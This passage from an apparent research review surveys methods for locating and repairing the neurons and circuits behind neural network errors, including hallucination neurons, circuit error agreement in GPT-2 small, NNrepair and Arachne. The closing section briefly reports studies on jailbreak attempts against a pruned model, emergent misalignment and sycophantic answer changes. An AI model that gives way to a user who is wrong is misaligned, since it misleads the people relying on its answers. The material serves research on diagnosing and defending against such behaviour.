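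The fourth step gives weak evidence of causation. Suppressing the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, though it should have raised accuracy if those neurons produced hallucinations. Suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy to 48.2%, more than half as large a drop, and doubling the selected neurons' activations also lowered it slightly. The significance test compared suppression with the unaltered model, so it doesn't show that suppressing the selected neurons has a different effect from suppressing random ones. The selected group may also have included neurons with negative weights, which are more active on correct answers.

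In the fifth step, the TriviaQA and BioASQ selections for Gemma shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance. No neuron appeared in all three selections, but every classifier performed better than chance on the two collections it wasn't trained on, and the one trained on TriviaQA scored 0.868 on BioASQ. Classifiers can evidently detect a shared signal through different neurons.

### Predicting errors without controlling them

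The signal generalizes less well when the tasks differ more. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, selected neurons in five models for general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code. Classifiers using these neurons had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the task they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement, so it usually ranked right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

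Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that different subjects have different hallucination mechanisms. The answer format could also contribute. If a model's mistakes on code are mostly "yes" answers, a classifier can find them by detecting "yes", but it will fail on a task where the mistakes are mostly "no".

Setting the selected neurons to zero in three models changed the hallucination rate by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

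Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found that the choice of neurons may matter little once a group is large enough. They predicted wrong answers to medical questions from neuron activations in one layer, measured before the model began to answer. Selected neurons beat random ones mainly in groups smaller than about 50, and the difference was almost gone at 300. In Llama-3.1-8B, 500 random neurons gave an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best classifier. This is compatible with the advantage Gao and colleagues found for selected neurons, since most of their groups were small and they drew the random neurons from the whole model. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, changing the neurons or directions associated with hallucination did not reliably reduce hallucination.

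*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a study of invented references, reports more success. It added a small squared penalty to the sparse penalty to encourage similar neurons to share the weight. It then repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the training data and kept neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the runs. For Qwen2.5-32B, this left 30 to 224 neurons for each part of a reference, such as its title or authors.

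| Part of the reference | Accuracy of the unaltered model | With that part's neurons off | With random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Journal or conference | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI (a permanent identifier) | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Accuracy rose clearly for two of the five parts. Each test used about 100 references, so each gain amounts to six or seven references. Switching off the neurons selected for the year also raised accuracy on authors to 23.2%, almost as much as switching off the neurons selected for authors, so the effects were not specific to one part.

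Multiplying the title neurons by four reduced accuracy on titles to 4.7%, but also on authors to zero and on DOIs to 2.4%. This looks like general damage, and Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons for comparison.

### Communities of neurons

Grouping neurons avoids having to choose arbitrarily between similar ones. Shilov and colleagues grouped neurons by linking those that repeatedly rank among the most influential for the same prompts. The weight of each link is a z-score, which is the observed number of shared prompts minus the number expected by chance, divided by the standard deviation. If two neurons share 300 prompts when the expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, their z-score is 20. The researchers kept links with at least five shared prompts and a z-score of at least 8.

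They divided this graph with the Leiden algorithm, which moves neurons between groups, merges groups and repeats the process to increase a quality score. In its standard form, the score they used adds up the following for every group:

(total weight of the links inside) − γ × (number of pairs inside).

The resolution γ sets how strong the links must be. Suppose neuron q is linked to neurons p and r, with weight 300 each, but p and r are not linked to each other.

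| γ | Score of {p, q, r} | Score of {p, q} or {q, r} | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 216 | 172 | all three together |
| 256 | −168 | 44 | one pair and one single neuron |
| 512 | −936 | −212 | three single neurons |

At 256, q pairs equally well with p and r, but each neuron can belong to only one community, so the algorithm must separate q from one of them. Shilov and colleagues reduced this problem by combining the results from six values of γ. The combined results explained part of the prediction on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 5.7% for the best single value and about 3% for communities with shuffled members.

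A community passed the ablation test on a prompt if it met three conditions in at least one layer:

1. Removing the community changed the prediction substantially.
2. Keeping the community and removing the other neurons in the same layers changed it very little.
3. Removing all the neurons in those layers changed it substantially, so the layers mattered in the first place.

The second and third conditions left untouched a few neurons that are influential on more than 20% of prompts. A language model then classified the communities found at one resolution according to their function.

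| Function | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases, such as "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Holding back or favouring particular words | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting, such as closing brackets | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Completing parts of words | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Vocabulary of a topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Retrieval and calculation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
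| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

None of these classes represents errors. The closest is a subtype of the second class, whose communities promote a word in unrelated contexts, often wrongly. About 5% of the 1,378 communities the researchers reviewed by hand belonged to this subtype. These communities would be natural candidates for error sub-networks, but nobody has compared their activity on right and wrong predictions. Other communities in the second class prevent errors by suppressing a common word that the model would otherwise predict in the wrong place.

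The search could also have missed error sub-networks. It depends on the prompts used to build the graph, so rare errors may leave too few links for the search to detect them. It examines only the last token of each prompt, but a mistake may involve neurons at several positions.

Mostafa and Mondal (2021), in *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, had already built graphs of this kind for small image classifiers. They linked two neurons by how often both exceeded their average activation on images of the same class. In many layers, the communities became more distinct as training accuracy rose. Longer training could have caused both changes, and the researchers did not ablate the communities or compare right and wrong answers.

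### Whether joint activity matters for errors

The best evidence that neurons in a language model work jointly comes from correct behaviour. Shilov and colleagues tested every subset of the six neurons that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how much the prediction changed. With the other neurons in those layers removed, the divergence was 0.06 with all six present and at most 0.07 after removing any one of them. Removing all six raised it to 4.56. Testing one neuron at a time would have made all six seem unimportant.

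The evidence linking small groups of neurons to errors is indirect. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) examined neurons in Llama3-8B that each apply a simple rule to a sum, such as responding when the first number is even. On average, more of these neurons were active on problems the model got wrong than on problems it got right, but their combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. The strength of that combined push is therefore more informative about these errors than the number of active neurons, though the study doesn't show that any particular combination caused them.

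Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, measured how strongly pairs of entries in the residual stream rose and fell together as a model read a text. They used these correlations to predict perplexity, which is higher when the model finds the text harder to predict. In three small models, the correlations explained 85% to 91% of the variation in perplexity, while individual activations explained at most 43%. But the predictor had hundreds of times as many inputs when it used correlations, and perplexity depends heavily on the text itself. The result is about how hard whole passages are to predict, and it does not identify a group of neurons behind wrong answers.

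The success of H-Neurons doesn't settle the question either, because a linear classifier only adds up its weighted inputs. In the example network, a classifier that gave a1 and b2 a weight of 1 each and flagged any total above 1.5 would find all four errors, which depend on the pair. But two neurons that each made errors slightly more likely on their own would also get positive weights. To tell these cases apart, researchers could add the product of the two activations to the classifier and check whether the classifier then predicts errors on new questions better than it did with the separate activations alone.

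The joint activity of neurons has therefore not yet been shown to matter for errors in language models. Researchers could test this causally by applying the subset ablations of Shilov and colleagues to wrong answers. Removing either of two neurons should correct an error that needs both, but if either neuron is enough to produce the error, only removing both will help.

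## Testing whether a circuit reproduces a model's mistakes

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers propose as the mechanism of some behaviour. They usually test it by ablating the rest of the network and checking how well the circuit alone performs the task. A circuit can do well on this test without explaining any of the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how often circuits give the same wrong answers as the full model.

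### Two rates of agreement

For every input, Zhang and colleagues take the highest-scoring answer from a fixed list of candidates, once for the full model and once for the circuit. They then calculate two rates:

- Correct agreement is the share of passing inputs on which the circuit gives the model's answer.
- Error agreement is the share of failing inputs on which the circuit gives the model's answer, which means the same wrong answer.

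If the model is wrong and the circuit gives the right answer or a different wrong one, that counts as disagreement. In the example network, a circuit that labelled all ten photographs "dog" would agree with the network on all six right answers and none of the four wrong ones. It would classify these photographs more accurately than the network but explain none of the network's errors.

### The indirect object task

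The main experiments use a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters and 12 attention layers of 12 heads each. Each head moves information between tokens separately from the others.

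The circuit contains 26 attention heads. Some of them detect that "John" appears twice. S-Inhibition heads then steer later heads away from the repeated name, and Name Mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Two Negative Name Movers lower the score of the name they attend to, which may keep the model from being overconfident. With all other heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the model's average lead for the right name over the wrong one.

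In the main test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time while reproducing none of its mistakes, so a single overall agreement rate is uninformative.

### Choosing the replacement values

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the activations of units outside the circuit. The replacement can be zero (zero ablation), the unit's average over reference inputs (mean ablation) or its value on one other input (resample ablation). It can also be a constant trained to keep the output as close as possible to the full model's (optimal ablation).

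For the indirect object task, the reference inputs are sentences of the same form with three different names, so no name repeats. Averaging over these sentences keeps the information that a name comes next but removes information about which name to choose.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways an ablation can do damage. It deletes the information a unit carried, and the replacement value may also pass wrong information to the rest of the model, which the paper calls spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small on this task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. All four methods delete the same information, so the extra damage from the other three comes from spoofing.

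Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of ablation also affects what a circuit has to explain. Under mean ablation, the indirect object circuit only has to account for which name the model predicts, while under zero ablation it would also have to account for why the model predicts a name at all.

Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. For example, if the model scores the right name 3 points above the wrong one on each of two prompts, a circuit that scores it 6 points above on one prompt and 0 on the other has the same average but differs from the model on both.

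### Agreement on right and wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues tested the manual circuit and three circuits found by automated searches. ACDC checks connections one at a time and removes those whose removal barely changes the output. EAP-IG uses derivatives to estimate how much each connection matters, and Edge Pruning trains an adjustable gate on every connection. All three searches looked for circuits that matched the model's full output probabilities, including on prompts the model got wrong.

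Each cell below gives correct agreement followed by error agreement, in percent.

| Circuit | Size | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 99.5 / 15.2 | 91.2 / 40.6 | 100.0 / 10.0 |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3 / 11.8 | 91.5 / 24.8 | 99.7 / 8.1 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1 / 41.7 | 97.8 / 51.4 | 99.8 / 44.0 |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 98.3 / 11.4 | 93.7 / 17.6 | 99.2 / 15.2 |

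Under mean ablation, the four circuits reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Each prompt had only two candidate names, so a circuit that didn't reproduce an error had to give the right name. The manual circuit therefore answered correctly on about 85% of the prompts that GPT-2 small got wrong. It still scored 0.956 on a common scale where an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

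Resampling raised agreement with the model's errors in all four circuits but lowered agreement with its correct answers. Part of the improvement may come from the circuits choosing the wrong name more often.

The results were less one-sided on a task where a four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function. The model must choose the next argument name from 14 candidates, and it was wrong on 35% of the test prompts. Under mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit with 500 edges reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right answers. Guessing would reproduce about 7% of either, so this circuit captures much of what produces the errors, though it disagrees with the model on about a third of all prompts. Under optimal ablation, right answers were again reproduced more often than errors, as is usual, at 89.9% against 60.0%.

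A poor circuit can also produce a small gap. For the manual circuit on this task, switching from mean to resample ablation reduced the gap from 41.3 to 8.2 points, mainly because correct agreement fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

The larger models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Zhang and colleagues tested all three on difficult multiple-choice science questions, Llama and Gemma on easier ones, and Llama on subtraction. They kept between 0.1% and 100% of each model's connections. Correct agreement was often higher than error agreement, but the difference varied with the model, the task and the size of the circuit. For example, a circuit with 1% of Gemma's connections reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and 54.4% of its errors on the difficult questions.

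### Rarity, weighting and small margins

The rarity of errors in the prompts used to find the circuits may contribute to the larger gaps in GPT-2 small, but it cannot explain the gap in Gemma. Only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to find the GPT-2 small circuits led to errors, so the errors may have had little effect on the searches. For Gemma, 38.4% of the questions used to find the circuit led to errors, and the gap was still 26 points.

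Zhang and colleagues tested whether a circuit reproduces a model's mistakes by changing the ACDC search for GPT-2 small. In one version, errors received half the total weight. Another used 500 errors and 500 right answers.

| Search | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.7% | 9.3% | 89.4 points |
| Half the weight on errors | 91.0% | 37.0% | 54.0 points |
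| Equal numbers of errors and right answers | 91.4% | 44.2% | 47.2 points |

These changes closed 40% and 47% of the gap, but seven to eight points of each reduction came from reproducing fewer right answers. At the error rate in the main test, reweighting would reproduce about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer right answers per 100,000 prompts.

Another possibility is that the model only narrowly prefers its wrong answers, so even a small disturbance would change them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct answers that the model preferred to its second choice by a similar margin. In GPT-2 small under mean ablation, matching the margins reduced the manual circuit's gap from 84.3 to 80.1 points (5%). The reductions were 7% for ACDC, 6% for Edge Pruning and 31% for EAP-IG.

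Small margins mattered more in some of the larger models. On the difficult science questions, a Llama circuit with 2% of the model's connections reproduced 80.0% of all right answers, but only 46.7% of those with margins similar to the errors' margins. It reproduced 54.9% of the errors, so margins can account for the whole gap between right answers and errors in this case. They cannot account for the whole gap in Gemma on the easier questions, where 15 to 21 points remained in circuits with 5% to 20% of the connections.

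### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues next searched for nodes missing from the manual circuit among 3,574 candidates, each a single head at one position in the sentence. They used derivatives to find promising additions, then exact calculations on the training prompts to decide which to keep. The search score rose with error agreement and fell slightly with each added node. Losing up to half a point of correct agreement did not lower the score, but each further point lost offset eight points of error agreement.

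The search added 63 nodes to the original 26. The next table shows the results on 26,000 new prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 225 wrong.

| Circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.34% | 14.2% |
| With the 63 selected nodes | 98.93% | 75.1% |
| With a fixed bias towards the repeated name | 98.93% | 20.4% |

The extended circuit reproduced 169 of the model's errors, 137 more than the original circuit, but it reproduced 106 fewer right answers. Any change that made the circuit favour the repeated name would reproduce some errors, so Zhang and colleagues tested a bias towards that name as a control. They set the bias to match the extended circuit's agreement with the model on right answers, and it reproduced far fewer errors.

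They also tried random extensions with a similar structure, which reproduced 17.3% to 41.3% of the errors, with a median of 29.3%. Restoring more of the model evidently brings back some errors whichever nodes are chosen, but the selected nodes reproduced many more than any of the random extensions.

The loss in agreement on right answers is less certain. In a check on another 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5 points the search allowed. Right answers are about 112 times as common as errors, so a loss above roughly 0.54 points would outweigh the gain on errors. With a loss of 0.85 points, the extended circuit would match GPT-2 small on fewer prompts overall than the original circuit does. Under resample ablation, agreement on errors rose less, from 40.9% to 60.9%, but correct agreement also rose, from 91.4% to 97.7%.

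### Two routes to the wrong name

The added nodes affect which name the existing heads copy. An attention head calculates a query at the token where it writes and a key for each token it can read. It attends most to tokens whose keys match the query and copies information from them. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the missing nodes change the queries of the Name Movers and others change the keys.

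The change to the queries depends on the object in the sentence. For example, GPT-2 small completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". The added heads carry information about the bone to the S-Inhibition heads, which changes the signal those heads send to the Name Movers. The Name Movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

To test this route, Zhang and colleagues inserted the altered S-Inhibition signal from the extended circuit into the Name Movers' queries in the original circuit. The original circuit then gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

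They also tried the reverse, replacing the information that the added heads in the extended circuit took from the object with what those heads would take from "snack". The rest of the prompt stayed the same. This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they repeated the test with the S-Inhibition heads' output held at its earlier values, 68 of these repairs (nearly two-thirds) disappeared, so they depended on those heads. The others must have worked in another way.

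The change to the keys begins in the first layer, where five added heads process the correct name. Their output makes the Name Movers attend less to that name and the Negative Name Movers attend more to it. Both changes make the circuit less likely to choose that name. In one example, the circuit chooses "Vanessa" when the answer should be "Katie". Inserting only the altered keys for the correct name into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Altering the keys at other positions reproduced none.

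Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, which is 18 more than 137, at least 18 of the errors can be produced by either route alone. The extended circuit still misses 56 of the 225 errors in the test, so the routes do not explain all of GPT-2 small's mistakes.

Other work suggests that the object affects this task. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for prompts on which the manual circuit differs most from GPT-2 small, and found that many involved giving a kiss or a necklace. They suggested that heads outside the circuit respond to romantic objects.

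### A feature that accompanies errors without causing them

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found an even stronger effect of the object. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that mentioned "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. They counted any continuation except the right name as a failure, even a reasonable one that used a pronoun, so these rates are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues.

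They then compared 24,576 learned features on failing and passing prompts. The feature with the largest difference was active on 69% of the failing prompts and 1% of the passing ones. It was labelled as responding to cryptographic keys, but it responds to the word "keys" and was also active on the three "keys" prompts that the model got right. Judged by support alone, it would still be an excellent discriminative pattern.

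Setting the feature to zero did not repair the errors. Accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one prompt. When the researchers ran the analysis on five different sets of prompts, the failures on "keys" recurred every time, but this feature ranked first only once. The researchers ablated only one feature in one layer, so a group of features or an earlier layer might still cause the errors.

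### A checklist for causal claims

Together, these experiments suggest four tests for a proposed error sub-network:

1. Restoring the group to a circuit that lacks it produces the model's particular wrong answer.
2. Removing the group from the full model repairs that answer.
3. Random groups of the same size, in the same layers and with the same kinds of unit, do neither.
4. The results hold on inputs that played no part in finding the group.

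The circuit must give the same wrong answer as the model, because general damage to a network also produces errors. This requirement is stricter on tasks with many possible answers. If the only possible answers are two names, any sufficiently strong push away from the right name produces the model's wrong answer.

Removing a group of neurons may not fix an error the group helped cause, because other units may take over. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover heads, the right name's lead in the model's output fell by only 5%, because backup heads began to do the same job.

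If strengthening a group fixes the errors, that is weaker evidence that the group caused them, because it may have been working properly all along. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied seven models that often wrote the wrong number of closing parentheses in code. Some heads and neurons reliably favoured the right number, but less reliable ones outweighed them. Strengthening the reliable ones, which had not caused the errors, raised accuracy from 0% to around 100% in some models.

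A circuit can easily outperform random groups. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections, and every circuit ranked above all its random sets. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), circuits for telling living things from objects scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher than random ones.

A group can also beat random groups because it matters for everything the model does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found circuits of attention heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. Ablating these circuits generally did more harm than ablating random groups of the same size and type. But with one of the two search methods, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating other tasks' circuits. A stricter control for an error sub-network would be a group that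 matters equally for right answers on the same task.

Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but varied more between inputs. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's individual circuits made up only about 4% of a typical circuit. Mining those circuits with a minimum support of 50% would therefore miss most of the neurons involved in any single answer.

The extension Zhang and colleagues found passes the tests for restoration, random groups and new data. They counted repairs in the extended circuit, which does not establish that removing the 63 nodes would repair the full model. They also did not measure whether these nodes are active together more often on errors. They studied one circuit in one small model in detail, left its MLPs unchanged, and do not claim that the same routes explain errors elsewhere. They consider error agreement necessary but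 not sufficient for a good explanation.

The older methods pass fewer of the tests. Livanos and Davidson's backbones pass only the fourth, and only as predictors of errors. Hashemifar and colleagues came closer to the restoration test by exciting a suspicious path, but they counted any wrong answer as a success. The multiplication feature that Zhao and colleagues switched off in Llama passed the removal test on a single answer.

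## Using localisation for repair, pruning, robustness and architecture changes

Locating the units behind a network's errors is most useful if it helps someone fix those errors. A group of units can be useful for repair without passing every causal test, as long as changing it corrects more answers than it breaks. Researchers have tried repairs that target single weights, neurons, attention heads and whole blocks of layers, but nobody appears to have corrected a network by changing a mined, connected error sub-network. Livanos came closest by removing backbone neurons to reduce unfair predictions. Livanos and Davidson corrected birdsong labels without changing the network.

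### Restoring a normal pattern with NNrepair

Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, adjust the weights of one layer so that failing inputs produce the activity typical of correct answers. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a decision tree on one layer's activations, as Prophecy does, to find patterns of active and inactive neurons that go with correct answers. Keep the most common pattern for each class.
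2. Compare each failing input with the pattern for its true class, and treat any neuron that departs from the pattern as suspicious.
3. Score the weights feeding each suspicious neuron. The score is the average size of the signal through that weight on failing inputs, minus the average on passing inputs. Select the top 10%.
4. Use a constraint solver, a program that finds numbers satisfying a list of conditions, to find small changes to these weights that make both the failing and the passing inputs of the class fit the pattern.
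5. Repeat this for every class and combine the repaired versions.

In their worked example, inputs that the network correctly assigns to class 0 leave neuron N2 inactive and activate N3. The input (1.5, 2) also belongs to class 0, but it activates both neurons, and the network assigns it to class 1. N2 receives 2.5 from neuron N0 with a weight of 2, and 2.75 from neuron N1 with a weight of −1.5, so its sum is 5 − 4.125 = 0.875. The weight from N1 has the higher score, so the solver looks for a change δ that satisfies

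5 + (−1.5 + δ) × 2.75 ≤ 0,

along with similar conditions for the passing inputs of class 0. Lowering the weight by about 0.32 would be enough. The repair lowers it by 0.4, which switches N2 off and reduces the score for class 1 from 12.7 to 10.5, and the network then answers correctly.

A second example shows a limit of any method that records only whether neurons are active. The network misclassifies the input (0.6, 1), which belongs to class 1, even though this input activates the same neurons as a similar one that the network classifies correctly. Its activation pattern is already normal, so there is no pattern to restore. Usman and colleagues repair such errors in the output layer, where the solver's conditions require the correct label to have the highest score.

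They tested both kinds of repair on networks that read MNIST digits or classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Some networks had learned from poisoned data to answer "7" or "horse" when an image has a white square in the corner. Others had to classify adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors. In the last two columns, the first number is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the kind of image the repair targeted. The second number, where there is one, is the change on ordinary images.

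| Target of the repair | Accuracy before | Hidden-layer repair | Output-layer repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, weaker network | 96.34% | +0.20 | 0 |
| Digits, stronger network | 98.89% | +0.02 | 0 |
| Photographs | 81.04% | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| Poisoned digits | 10.38% | +1.81 / −0.01 | +45.56 / −3.11 |
| Poisoned photographs | 15.89% | +0.81 / +0.02 | +3.77 / −0.61 |
| Adversarial digits | 28.37% | +3.87 / −4.15 | +10.40 / −3.14 |

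The gains on ordinary images are tiny. On the stronger digit network, the gain of 0.02 points is two images out of 10,000. The table shows the best of several ways of combining the repaired versions, chosen by their results on the same test images, so even these small gains may be partly luck.

Output-layer repair helped a great deal on the poisoned digits, and would raise overall accuracy if more than about 6% of the images contained the white square. For the adversarial digits, repair would raise overall accuracy only if the share of adversarial images exceeded about 23% with output-layer repair or 52% with hidden-layer repair.

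Among the repair tools, NNrepair comes closest to using mined groups. It learns activation patterns for both wrong and right answers, and uses them to choose the failing inputs for hidden-layer repair. However, each pattern covers only one layer, and the repair adjusts the neurons that depart from the pattern without testing whether they jointly cause errors. The pattern-based repair also did little to fix errors on the poisoned digits, although those errors had a common planted cause.

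### Searching for better weights with Arachne

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Arachne*, select a few individual weights and search directly for better values. They calculate two quantities for each weight. Gradient loss is the size of the derivative of the training loss with respect to the weight, which is large if a small change to the weight would greatly affect the error. Forward impact measures how much the weight contributes to the output. For the weight wᵢⱼ from neuron i to neuron j, it is

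(oᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₗ oₗwₗⱼ) × ∂O/∂oⱼ,

where oᵢ is the average activation of neuron i and O is the network's output. The fraction is the weight's share of the input to neuron j, and the derivative is the effect of neuron j on the output.

Arachne calculates both quantities on failing inputs and divides each by one plus its value on an equal number of passing inputs, which gives every weight two scores. It then keeps every weight that no other weight beats on both scores. If three weights score (5, 1), (3, 3) and (2, 2), it keeps the first two and drops the third, because the second beats it on both.

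The original version looked for new values with particle swarm optimisation, the technique Livanos and Davidson used to picture backbones. A revised version, which produced the results below, uses differential evolution. It starts with 100 candidate sets of values and creates new ones by adding part of the difference between two candidates to a third:

v = x₁ + F(x₂ − x₃).

If the three candidates give a weight the values 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5, and F is 0.5, the new value is 0.6. The new candidate replaces an old one if it is at least as good.

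To compare candidates, Arachne gives each correct answer 1 point and each wrong answer 1 / (loss + 1) points, then multiplies the points for the originally failing inputs by α, usually 10. If every wrong answer has a loss of 1, and so gets half a point, fixing a failing input adds 5 points and breaking a passing input subtracts 0.5. A candidate that fixes one input and breaks nine would therefore still score higher than one that changes no answers.

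Sohn and colleagues also tested whether Arachne could locate a fault they had planted. They altered one weight until at least 0.1% of the network's answers changed, then checked how highly Arachne ranked that weight. Arachne's AUROC was 0.995 on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and 1.000 on the traffic signs in GTSRB. Gradient loss alone scored 0.988 on CIFAR-10, 0.924 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.000 on GTSRB. Eniser and colleagues and Hashemifar and colleagues did not test their neuron scores on planted faults.

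The Fashion-MNIST network has about 79,400 weights, so even a score of 0.9945 means about 440 undamaged weights ranked above the damaged one on average. Arachne usually changes only about eight weights in this network, so it could easily leave out the damaged one. Natural errors may also involve many weights at once.

For natural errors, Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne a random tenth of each network's mistakes and compared the located weights with other choices.

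| Data | Weights changed | Chosen errors fixed | Correct answers broken | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Arachne's choice | 10.8% | 3.1% | −14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Highest gradient loss | 13.6% | 5.9% | −103 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 1.7% | 0.1% | +9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Arachne's choice | 8.7% | 0.7% | −17 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Highest gradient loss | 9.5% | 0.8% | −20 |
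| Fashion-MNIST | Random | 5.4% | 0.3% | −6 |
| GTSRB | Arachne's choice | 13.0% | 0.7% | +8 |
| GTSRB | Highest gradient loss | 10.7% | 0.8% | −8 |
| GTSRB | Random | 0.9% | 0.0% | +5 |

Changing the located weights fixed more of the chosen errors than changing random weights did, so localisation found places where a change has an effect. But changing the located weights also broke more correct answers, and changing random weights gave better overall accuracy on two of the three datasets.

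Arachne works better when all the failing inputs are the same kind of mistake. The most common mistake on CIFAR-10 was labelling cats as dogs, and Arachne fixed 83% of these errors in the images used for the repair and 71% in new images. But on new images, accuracy on dogs fell by 37 points while accuracy on cats rose by 40. The repair seems mainly to have made the network more likely to answer "cat". Adding a constant to the "cat" score might have much the same effect, so it would be a useful control.

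Repairing a gender classifier involved a similar trade-off. The error rate on photographs of women fell from 13.2% to 11.5%, while the rate for men rose from 2.7% to 5.6%. Women appear in 22% of the photographs, so among 1,000 photographs the repair would fix about four errors on women and add about 22 on men. Someone might still accept the lower overall accuracy to make the error rates more equal.

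### Why deleting a group can break correct answers

Pruning removes units or connections from a network, usually to make it smaller. It can also fix errors that the removed units cause, but deleting a neuron also removes it from the calculations where it was helping. In the example network, a1 and b2 are both active on all four failing inputs, but each is also active on three passing ones.

| Intervention | Failing inputs affected | Passing inputs affected |
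|---|---|---|
| Delete a1 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| Delete b2 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| Delete both | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
| Act only when both are active | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 |

The table shows how many correct answers each intervention puts at risk, though an affected answer may still be right. Deleting both neurons in the pair is the worst option here, even though the pair is a perfect sign of error. Deletion is likely to have more side effects the more a pattern depends on the combination of neurons rather than on each neuron alone.

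*Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) addresses this problem by removing the neurons that matter most for an unwanted ability relative to their importance for the model's overall performance. This protects neurons that matter for everything. The method would not help in the example, where a1 and b2 each have ordinary uses and cause errors only together.

### Pruning language models to change their behaviour

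Pruning can improve a language model. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes earlier work in which removing individual attention heads made models reason more accurately, and removing individual neurons made them generalise better.

Several experiments from 2026 prune a model to stop a specific behaviour. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), pruning raised the rate at which a model refused harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2%. The pruned model also assigned a much lower probability to the first word of an unsafe answer. An analysis of its predictions suggested that it still understood language as well as before. However, the refusal rate covers only harmful requests, so a model that refused almost everything would also score well.

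Pruning can also remove the content of a harmful answer without making the model refuse. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that when users tried to get around the safeguards of a pruned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some answers looked harmful but contained nonsensical or useless suggestions. Others did the opposite of what the user asked, such as condemning a genocide instead of praising it. The paper also reports that targeted pruning was much more effective than pruning random weights against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely.

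Some unwanted behaviours are hard to separate from useful ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) examines models that change their answer when a user disagrees. Changing the answer is harmful if the user is wrong, but useful if the user is correcting a mistake. Pruning appears to have reduced both kinds of change. The components involved may simply make the model's answer depend on what the user says, in which case deleting them would reduce the useful changes along with the harmful ones.

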